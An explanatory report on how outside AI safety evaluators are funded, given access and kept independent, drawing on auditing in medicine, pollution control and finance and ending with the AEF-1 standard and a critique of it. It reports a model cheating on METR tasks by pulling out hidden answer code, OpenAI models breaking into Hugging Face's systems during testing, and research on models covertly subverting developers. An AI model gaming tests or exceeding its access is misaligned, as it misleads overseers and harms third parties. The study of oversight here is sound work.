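# Disclosure and replication requirements for AI safety evaluators

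## Who evaluates AI models, and what the developer controls

An AI safety evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and reports what it finds. It might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, do AI research without people, or deceive the company that runs it. The companies that build the models (the developers), such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, run many of these tests themselves. But developers have a stake in the results because they want to release their models. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

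Before release, only the developer has the model, so the developer's terms determine what outside evaluators can test and often what they may publish. Researchers and evaluators have proposed rules on disclosure, publication and replication to compensate for this dependence.

### Kinds of evaluator

The best-known evaluators are small research organisations, many of them non-profits, and most specialise. METR measures how well models carry out long software and research tasks on their own. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate non-profit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as "AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals". SecureBio concentrates on biological risks, and Transluce studies mental health,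 among other subjects.

Several governments run their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers don't fund either one, though both began with access that developers granted voluntarily.

Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Accenture, the consulting company, agreed in September 2026 to evaluate Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Chris Canal, chief executive of EquiStamp, a much smaller firm, described one of its problems in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity test, built on software flaws not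 yet made public, and each such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Academics usually have the loosest arrangements with developers. Many test a model that is already on sale and publish a paper, with no contract and no agreed procedure for telling the developer about a flaw. Speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted "safe harbors", or legal protection, for such researchers when they probe a model in good faith. Academics can also work with a developer. At the workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the company's collaboration with Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models on a broad set of tests for language models.

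### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a useful example because METR (2026) published the terms along with the results. METR's work on three Anthropic models later that year shows some steps missing from the OpenAI case. All four evaluations were pre-deployment tests, meaning that METR examined each model before its developer released it.

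Developers choose which outside evaluators can test their models. Axios reported in July that outside testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. As a result, said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, "you have to stay on their good side." Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which accompanied the model's release in September, named two of its outside testers, METR and a firm called Frontier Design. Evaluators can test a model without the developer's permission only when the model is open to everyone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen past evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with a developer, and the other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone could download.

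METR signed what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for GPT-5.6 Sol, a contract that bars one party from passing on what it learns from the other. The agreement protected OpenAI's trade secrets, and in return METR saw things that outsiders normally do not, including the model's raw reasoning and accounts of incidents inside the company. Evaluators have their own reasons to protect confidential information, since a leak could end their access. In February, METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality, which covers its relationships with developers, its funding and its access to unreleased models. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but it accepts access and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

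The developer then decides which version of the model to share. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and a second version labelled "railfree". METR used both through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can slow or close that connection at any time. The version matters because a finished model refuses many dangerous requests. Testing it with its safeguards on shows whether they work, but reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an essay from the research group FAR.AI, argues for testing and reporting both the safeguards and what the model can do without them.

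An evaluator may also receive a version that is still in development. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 that date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model.

The developer also decides how long evaluators have access to a model. METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Short access especially hampers elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and computing power. A model that fails a task in a hurried test may complete it with better tools or more attempts, so too little time tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

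The evaluator designs the tests, and this is the part the developer controls least, but the results can be hard to interpret. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

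METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. So a developer can shape an evaluation through the evidence it supplies as well as the access it grants. METR (2026) relied more heavily on such evidence in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. The assessment drew mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR's own tests only supplemented these sources.

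Developers also have a say in the last step, publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone at their request. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For Anthropic's three models, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic printed in its system card. A system card is a developer's description of a new model, the tests it went through and the risks that remain.

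These powers have not prevented all published criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report that argued the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. But published criticism cannot show how independent evaluators are, because the public cannot tell when an evaluator has softened or dropped a finding to keep a developer's goodwill.

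### Evaluation and audit

METR called its first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. It has rejected the word "auditing" for them, though people often use it for this kind of work. METR did the evaluations under NDA and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release decision, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

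An evaluation is a test and a report of its result. An audit adds a formal relationship in which the auditor checks an organisation against agreed criteria, can demand the records it needs, and must report its findings to someone other than the organisation's managers. By this definition, METR's work in June 2026 was still not an audit. METR warned readers that the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". But it also called the evaluation an excellent step forward and favoured trying out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

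In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges that the model remains far from replacing its research staff and adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." In its fuller text, METR cautions that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake a limited test for certification.

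### The calls for embedded evaluators

For several years, until the second half of 2026, these arrangements mostly concerned specialists. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers who see only the finished model cannot catch problems like this, because they arise much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and testing the model alone does not assess those procedures.

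In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and former colleagues echoed the warning. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes what followed. On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to that of employees. They would have desks and badges, and could see the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and practices, and on the access they did or did not get, without editorial control by Anthropic. Within hours Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which both compete with Anthropic, expressed support.

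Ough saw reason to doubt that the companies would follow through, since OpenAI had announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. But Ough also saw reason for hope, because the companies have their own interest in carrying out a scheme that might help them avoid legislation.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed public calls for embedding from the heads of five companies: Amodei, Musk, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Under the signatories' conditions, a developer should use several evaluators that it does not own and that do no other significant business with it. Evaluators should control the conclusions of their reports, disclose their conflicts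 of interest and publish their methods and findings, with redactions only for narrow reasons and within a time limit. They should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unwelcome result. The signatories cited AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an existing example of such terms.

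Anthropic was the first to act, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It also mentioned a pledge, signed with other companies at the White House, to use outside auditors or evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can examine this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

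OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI gives each assessor only the resources it needs for an agreed task.

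An evaluator working in the developer's offices sees far more, but much of what it sees is secret, and it has more to lose if the relationship breaks down. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Five requirements

Most proposals for making evaluators trustworthy draw on five requirements, each of which guards against a different failure.

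- Evaluators disclose their interests: who funds them, and what personal or business ties they have to developers. Otherwise a reader cannot tell when an evaluator has something to gain from a mild verdict.
- Evaluators have a right to publish that does not depend on the developer's consent. Without it, the developer can bury a finding or wear it down in review, and the public sees only the good news.
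- Reports describe methods in enough detail for others to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon went from 11 hours to more than 270 on a single scoring decision, and a reader who saw only one figure would have had no way of knowing.
- A different team repeats important evaluations. Even an honest and open evaluator can make a mistake, or get a result that holds only for its own prompts and tools.
- Developers use several evaluators. One organisation has blind spots, and a developer that needs only one can pick the one it finds easiest to deal with.

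The September letter covers four of these in some form but leaves out replication. Replication is the hardest for an evaluator to arrange alone, because a second team needs access to the same model, which only the developer can grant.

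## What auditing and sponsored research in other fields have shown

Older fields share a basic problem with AI evaluation: the party being evaluated pays for the evaluation or chooses who does it. Drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, factories hire the people who measure their pollution, and companies choose the accountants who check their books. The evidence on what helps varies in quality. Researchers tested one reform of pollution audits in a randomised experiment on factories. Evidence on disclosure comes largely from laboratory games with students, and evidence on industry money in medicine comes from comparing trials that different sponsors chose to run.

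### Who pays for a drug trial

The broadest study of sponsors' influence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical research. The reviewers collected 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by manufacturers with other trials. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

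Manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship mattered.

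The reviewers then checked whether sponsored trials had weaker methods. They found no difference in how trials allocated patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane therefore attributed the gap to a bias that standard checklists don't detect. For example, a trial could compare the sponsor's drug with a weak rival and still pass every item.

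The conclusions of sponsored trials also agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). This supports giving evaluators editorial control, because a sponsor can influence the conclusions even when the numbers are sound.

The review is limited because trials were not assigned to sponsors at random. Companies may fund drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. The same problem affects *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Favourable trials may also attract more citations, which would make them more likely to be included in a sample of the most cited trials.

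Those 409 trials suggest that published methods help readers less than one might hope. The full protocol, or research plan, was available for 359 of them, and the results of these trials favoured the sponsor about as often as those of the other 50. Only five trials simply made their data available to others.

The medical evidence supports having AI evaluators disclose their funding and publish their methods, but it also shows that readers given both can still miss a bias. Medical reviewers had checklists that researchers had refined over decades, while readers of AI evaluations have less help because the field has no agreed equivalent.

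### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse, and tested the idea with jars of coins.

The experiment had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and suggested its value. The others acted as estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. One group of advisers did too, while the others earned more when the estimate was too high. Half of the advisers who gained from overestimates worked under a rule that estimators be told about this incentive in large bold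 type.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group wrote out the warning by hand. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full results.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
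| Coin jars: average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coin jars: estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: average advice | about $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimators' average earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made conflicted advisers exaggerate more in both experiments. Cain suggests that advisers may expect the estimator to discount their advice and so raise the number to compensate, and that they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In the house experiment, estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

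The coin experiment was flawed because even honest advisers guessed too low, so some exaggeration happened to move the advice closer to the truth. The second experiment, which used house prices, is more convincing because people judged those more accurately.

Sah later repeated the house experiment and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. The effects on estimators were weak or absent in the repeat, but when the results of both experiments were combined, disclosure left estimators financially worse off. Other experiments have found that disclosure can reduce bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it did so where advisers thought the client should come first, but that it increased bias where they thought self-interest was normal. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*,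 doubt that the favourable results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

Expert readers may not use a disclosure either. Maderer (2019), writing for Carnegie Mellon, described a study in which telling a journal's peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest changed neither their recommendations nor their ratings of the research.

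These experiments differ from AI evaluation. The advisers were anonymous, and in the house experiment they could build a reputation with one estimator, but only over four rounds. An AI evaluator publishes under its own name and hopes for more work. Cain also expects disclosure to help people who regularly deal with conflicted advice, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies. A regulator who reads many evaluations is more like these people than a member of the public who reads one.

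Disclosure also lets researchers look for patterns across many studies, a benefit that the experiments did not measure. Most trial reports name their funders, so researchers could compare thousands of trials and detect the pattern that Cochrane described. They could do the same for AI evaluations only if evaluators consistently disclosed their funding.

Letting people compare biased advice with unbiased advice seems to work better than a warning alone. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Robertson (2011) found that an unbiased adviser improved laypeople's decisions more than anything else, although laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one. Both results support using several evaluators, provided at least one has no stake in the answer.

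### Suppressed trial results

Disclosure requirements don't help if a study is never published. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract barred publication without the company's written consent. Dong found that the drugs were equivalent, and the company attacked the study. The company invoked the contract, and the university would not promise to defend its researchers in court, so Dong withdrew the paper in January 1995, shortly before *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, was due to print it. The paper came out in 1997. Pharmacist's Letter wrote in *Several levothyroxine products are bioequivalent to Synthroid* that Knoll, which by then owned the drug, had "blocked publication of this article for years".

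Medical schools became less willing to sign such contracts. In 2005 Michelle Mello and colleagues published a survey of the administrators who negotiate trial agreements at US medical schools. Of the 122 schools they approached, 107 responded. California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* reported that 93% would refuse a contract that kept researchers from publishing negative results.

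*Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) summarised the survey as showing that most schools had ruled out suppression, but many still let sponsors influence publication in other ways. Half of the administrators would let the sponsor draft the paper, 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, and 41% would let it stop researchers from sharing data with outsiders after the trial.

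Competition for funding helps explain these concessions. Industry paid for about 70% of US drug trials, so a school that insisted on strict terms could lose work to a more accommodating one. Mello wanted schools to share more information about their contracts and work toward agreement on proper standards, according to Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005). The survey recorded what administrators said they would accept, which may differ from what they signed.

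A right to publish is also less useful to researchers who cannot see all the evidence. An earlier Duke Health survey of agreements for multi-hospital trials found that, at the median medical school, only 1% guaranteed that authors could see all the data, although most guaranteed access to data from the school's own patients. METR was in a similar position when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, because it relied largely on scores and answers that Anthropic supplied.

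Contracts protect researchers who want to publish, but some results go unpublished because nobody writes them up. Medicine addressed this through registration, a public record of each trial made before it starts. In 2005 Psychiatric News reported an agreement between journals and drug companies to register all trials beyond the earliest phase. Readers could then compare the published paper with the original plan and see whether the company had changed its analysis. A 2007 US law required sponsors to register many trials and post results, usually within a year of completion.

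Many clinical trial sponsors missed the legal deadline for reporting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had posted results on time, and 36% had not posted any. Companies complied more often than universities. The law allowed large fines, but the regulator had not imposed any.

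AI evaluation has no compulsory register of tests. METR lists its own past evaluations, but outsiders cannot know how many tests by other evaluators went unreported. A register could show which reports are missing without disclosing dangerous details. Medicine's other safeguard, an analysis plan fixed in advance, would be harder to copy. Medical researchers can decide before a trial to count heart attacks or deaths, whereas METR had to work out how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's unusually frequent cheating.

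### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that changing the rules can make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

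Plants bought cheap audits with favorable results. They reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They chose about half at random and changed four things:

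- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, chosen at random. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

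Near the end of the study, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but in the back-checks, 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But some cheating continued. At plants under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

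The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly by polluting water less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research centre, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of this came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of pollution readings within the limit barely changed.

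Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. They also warned that the results might weaken over time if auditors began to collude with the people checking their work.

Gujarat's regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them.

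The experiment is good evidence for independent replication and for taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. It also supports proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluators. But Gujarat had advantages that AI evaluation lacks. More than 30 audit firms could do the work, and the regulator could order a plant's electricity cut off. Most importantly, auditors and back-checkers used the same instruments and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings suggested somebody had cheated. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different results by using different prompts, tools or scoring rules.

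### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditors have had settled methods for much longer, but these did not prevent the 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and a strict audit could have put both fees at risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partners in charge of an audit to hand over to colleagues after five years. It also required a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, to hire the auditor. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

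Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would not have been enough, since the state already limited how long an audit firm could serve one plant. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

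The effect of Sarbanes-Oxley is hard to measure because the main changes reached most public companies at around the same time. Foreign auditors offer a better comparison, since some governments let the American audit board (PCAOB) inspect them and others refused. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter. It has not made them reliably good, since in 2023 the board's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits reviewed, although the staff deliberately select many of the riskier ones.

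Credit ratings provide more evidence on how the source of payment affects evaluations. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that made companies pay agencies upfront, which weakens the threat to withhold a fee after a bad rating. The September letter on embedded evaluators similarly called for funding to continue after an unwelcome result.

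The accounting reforms support disclosure of evaluators' business ties, and limits on those ties when disclosure is not enough. These measures matter most for commercial evaluators such as Accenture, which sell many other services. Inspection of evaluators, perhaps as part of accreditation, would be harder to copy from accounting. An accounting inspector can check whether the auditor confirmed the bank balance, because written standards require evidence for such figures. An inspector of AI evaluators would have no comparable standard for deciding whether ten days of testing, or a particular set of prompts and tools, was enough to reveal what a model could do.

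## The AEF-1 standard and its rules on conflicts of interest

Some AI evaluators have agreed on basic rules, though they have nothing as detailed as accounting standards. AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, sets out the access, independence and openness that an outside evaluation needs. It is voluntary, and evaluators apply it to themselves.

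### Who wrote AEF-1 and what it covers

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the network, according to its *Governance* page. The other founding members listed in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) are METR, SecureBio, RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and a Princeton University project that tests AI agents. According to the same paper, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

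*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster as its first three authors. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, and Foster works on policy at METR. Another author, Samira Nedungadi, leads engineering for SecureBio's AI team. Evaluators therefore wrote rules that apply to their own field. They know from experience which restrictions spoil a test, but they also have an interest in conflict rules that their own staff and donors can satisfy.

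AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that it presupposes an evaluator with enough access to test something. They describe a 2025 exercise in which several governments' institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no published document shows Kenya running a model. Judging that exercise against AEF-1 would not show whether Kenya could have repeated it alone.

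### The requirements and the checklist

SecureBio works through the standard's five headings in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, which explains how it meets each one. Adan and colleagues also summarise the conditions on access and autonomy. These two accounts show what the standard asks for and how one evaluator has put it into practice:

- The evaluator needs sufficient access and resources. At a minimum, it can send the model any questions it likes, and ideally it can examine the model's internal workings. It also needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests. SecureBio asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, and its public report says so if the access was inadequate.
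- The evaluator keeps conflicts of interest to a minimum. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never on terms that depend on the result.
- The evaluator has analytic autonomy, which means that it decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. SecureBio shows developers its report in advance so that they can point out confidential business information.
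- The report describes methods and results openly. SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, the versions of the model it received and how long it had them.
- The evaluator protects sensitive information. SecureBio withholds details that could help someone cause biological harm, along with protected intellectual property, and indicates whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Developers cannot use redactions to hide poor results.

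The standard also contains a checklist, which evaluators can complete and publish with a report. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the "system provider" (the developer of the tested model) or a direct competitor. Because every evaluator answers the same questions, readers can compare reports and notice when an answer is missing. But evaluators fill in the checklist themselves, and the questions limit how informative their answers can be.

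### Early adopters

The AI Evaluator Forum named SecureBio, METR and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1 in its September 2026 letter. SecureBio made the most extensive written commitments, adopting the standard for every model assessment and adding its own rules. For example, it keeps some test tasks entirely private so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the tasks that others have seen. It also publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind.

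METR applied AEF-1 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR published a completed AEF-1 checklist with the report. It stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

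Transluce applied AEF-1 to an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health. It also wrote a public conflict-of-interest policy to meet one of the standard's requirements.

All three organisations helped write AEF-1, so their adoption of it is weak evidence that other evaluators would find it workable. Their documents are better evidence of how much the standard leaves open, especially on conflicts of interest, where Transluce and METR each added their own test.

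### What the conflict rules require

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer of the tested system have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Adopters of the standard interpret this to mean that a fee does not automatically amount to control. SecureBio charges some of the companies it works with, and Transluce would accept payment for an evaluation, although it had never done so as of November 2026.

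Section 2.3 requires each evaluator to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It also covers specific ties, including equity (shares or another ownership stake) and simultaneous employment.

Section 2.2 prohibits a developer from controlling its evaluator, but section 2.4 requires only the disclosure of conflicts of interest. An assessor who owned shares in the developer could therefore comply with section 2.4 by reporting them. Disclosure is a weak safeguard, because advisers in experiments gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

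Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* goes further. Staff must report potential conflicts before they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to inform the public. Transluce may then remove them from the work (recusal) or have the work checked more closely. Recusal is compulsory for anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, whether directly or through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependent. These rules apply to employees, board members and supervised contractors. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

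Recusal improves on disclosure because the conflicted person no longer does the evaluation. But the policy sets no figure for a "significant" interest, so Transluce has to decide how many shares require recusal. Recusal is also compulsory only for interests in the developer under evaluation. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic could still evaluate an OpenAI model unless Transluce decided otherwise, even though a damaging report might help Anthropic.

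METR's broader test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less because of the tie. This could cover a friendship, a former job or a stake in a competitor without listing each one, but it relies on METR to judge how its own ties look to others. Transluce's rule is easier to check, since a person either works for a developer or does not, while METR's is harder to evade with a technically correct answer. An evaluator could use both, with automatic recusal for the clearest conflicts and METR's test for everything else.

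In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a stricter position than AEF-1's.

### Bak-Coleman's critique

On 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which traced the money and careers that link the Forum's members to the AI industry. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then examined the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December. That article called AEF-1 "Swiss cheese" and is the most detailed criticism of its rules on conflicts of interest.

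The essay begins with an invented case about two siblings who start an AI company, with their father as a possible investor. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave up. He worries that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if he wrote a harsh report, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

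The word "specific" matters because Section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator in the brother's position would have plenty to disclose. The checklist fails when an evaluator answers only its questions, which is also when readers most need it to work.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of AEF-1 covers other subjects, such as access and methods. The complaint about AEF-1's sources is stronger, because nearly all of its 39 references concern AI and about a third cite the authors' own work, although medicine has decades of research on conflicts of interest.

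### Recent and prospective jobs

AEF-1's employment question covers people who work for a developer or its direct competitor at the same time as they work on the evaluation. It misses someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract or is discussing a job. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

| Assessor | Tie | Evaluation | Where the tie was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of METR's team | In talks with Anthropic about a job | METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | The disclosures in METR's own report |
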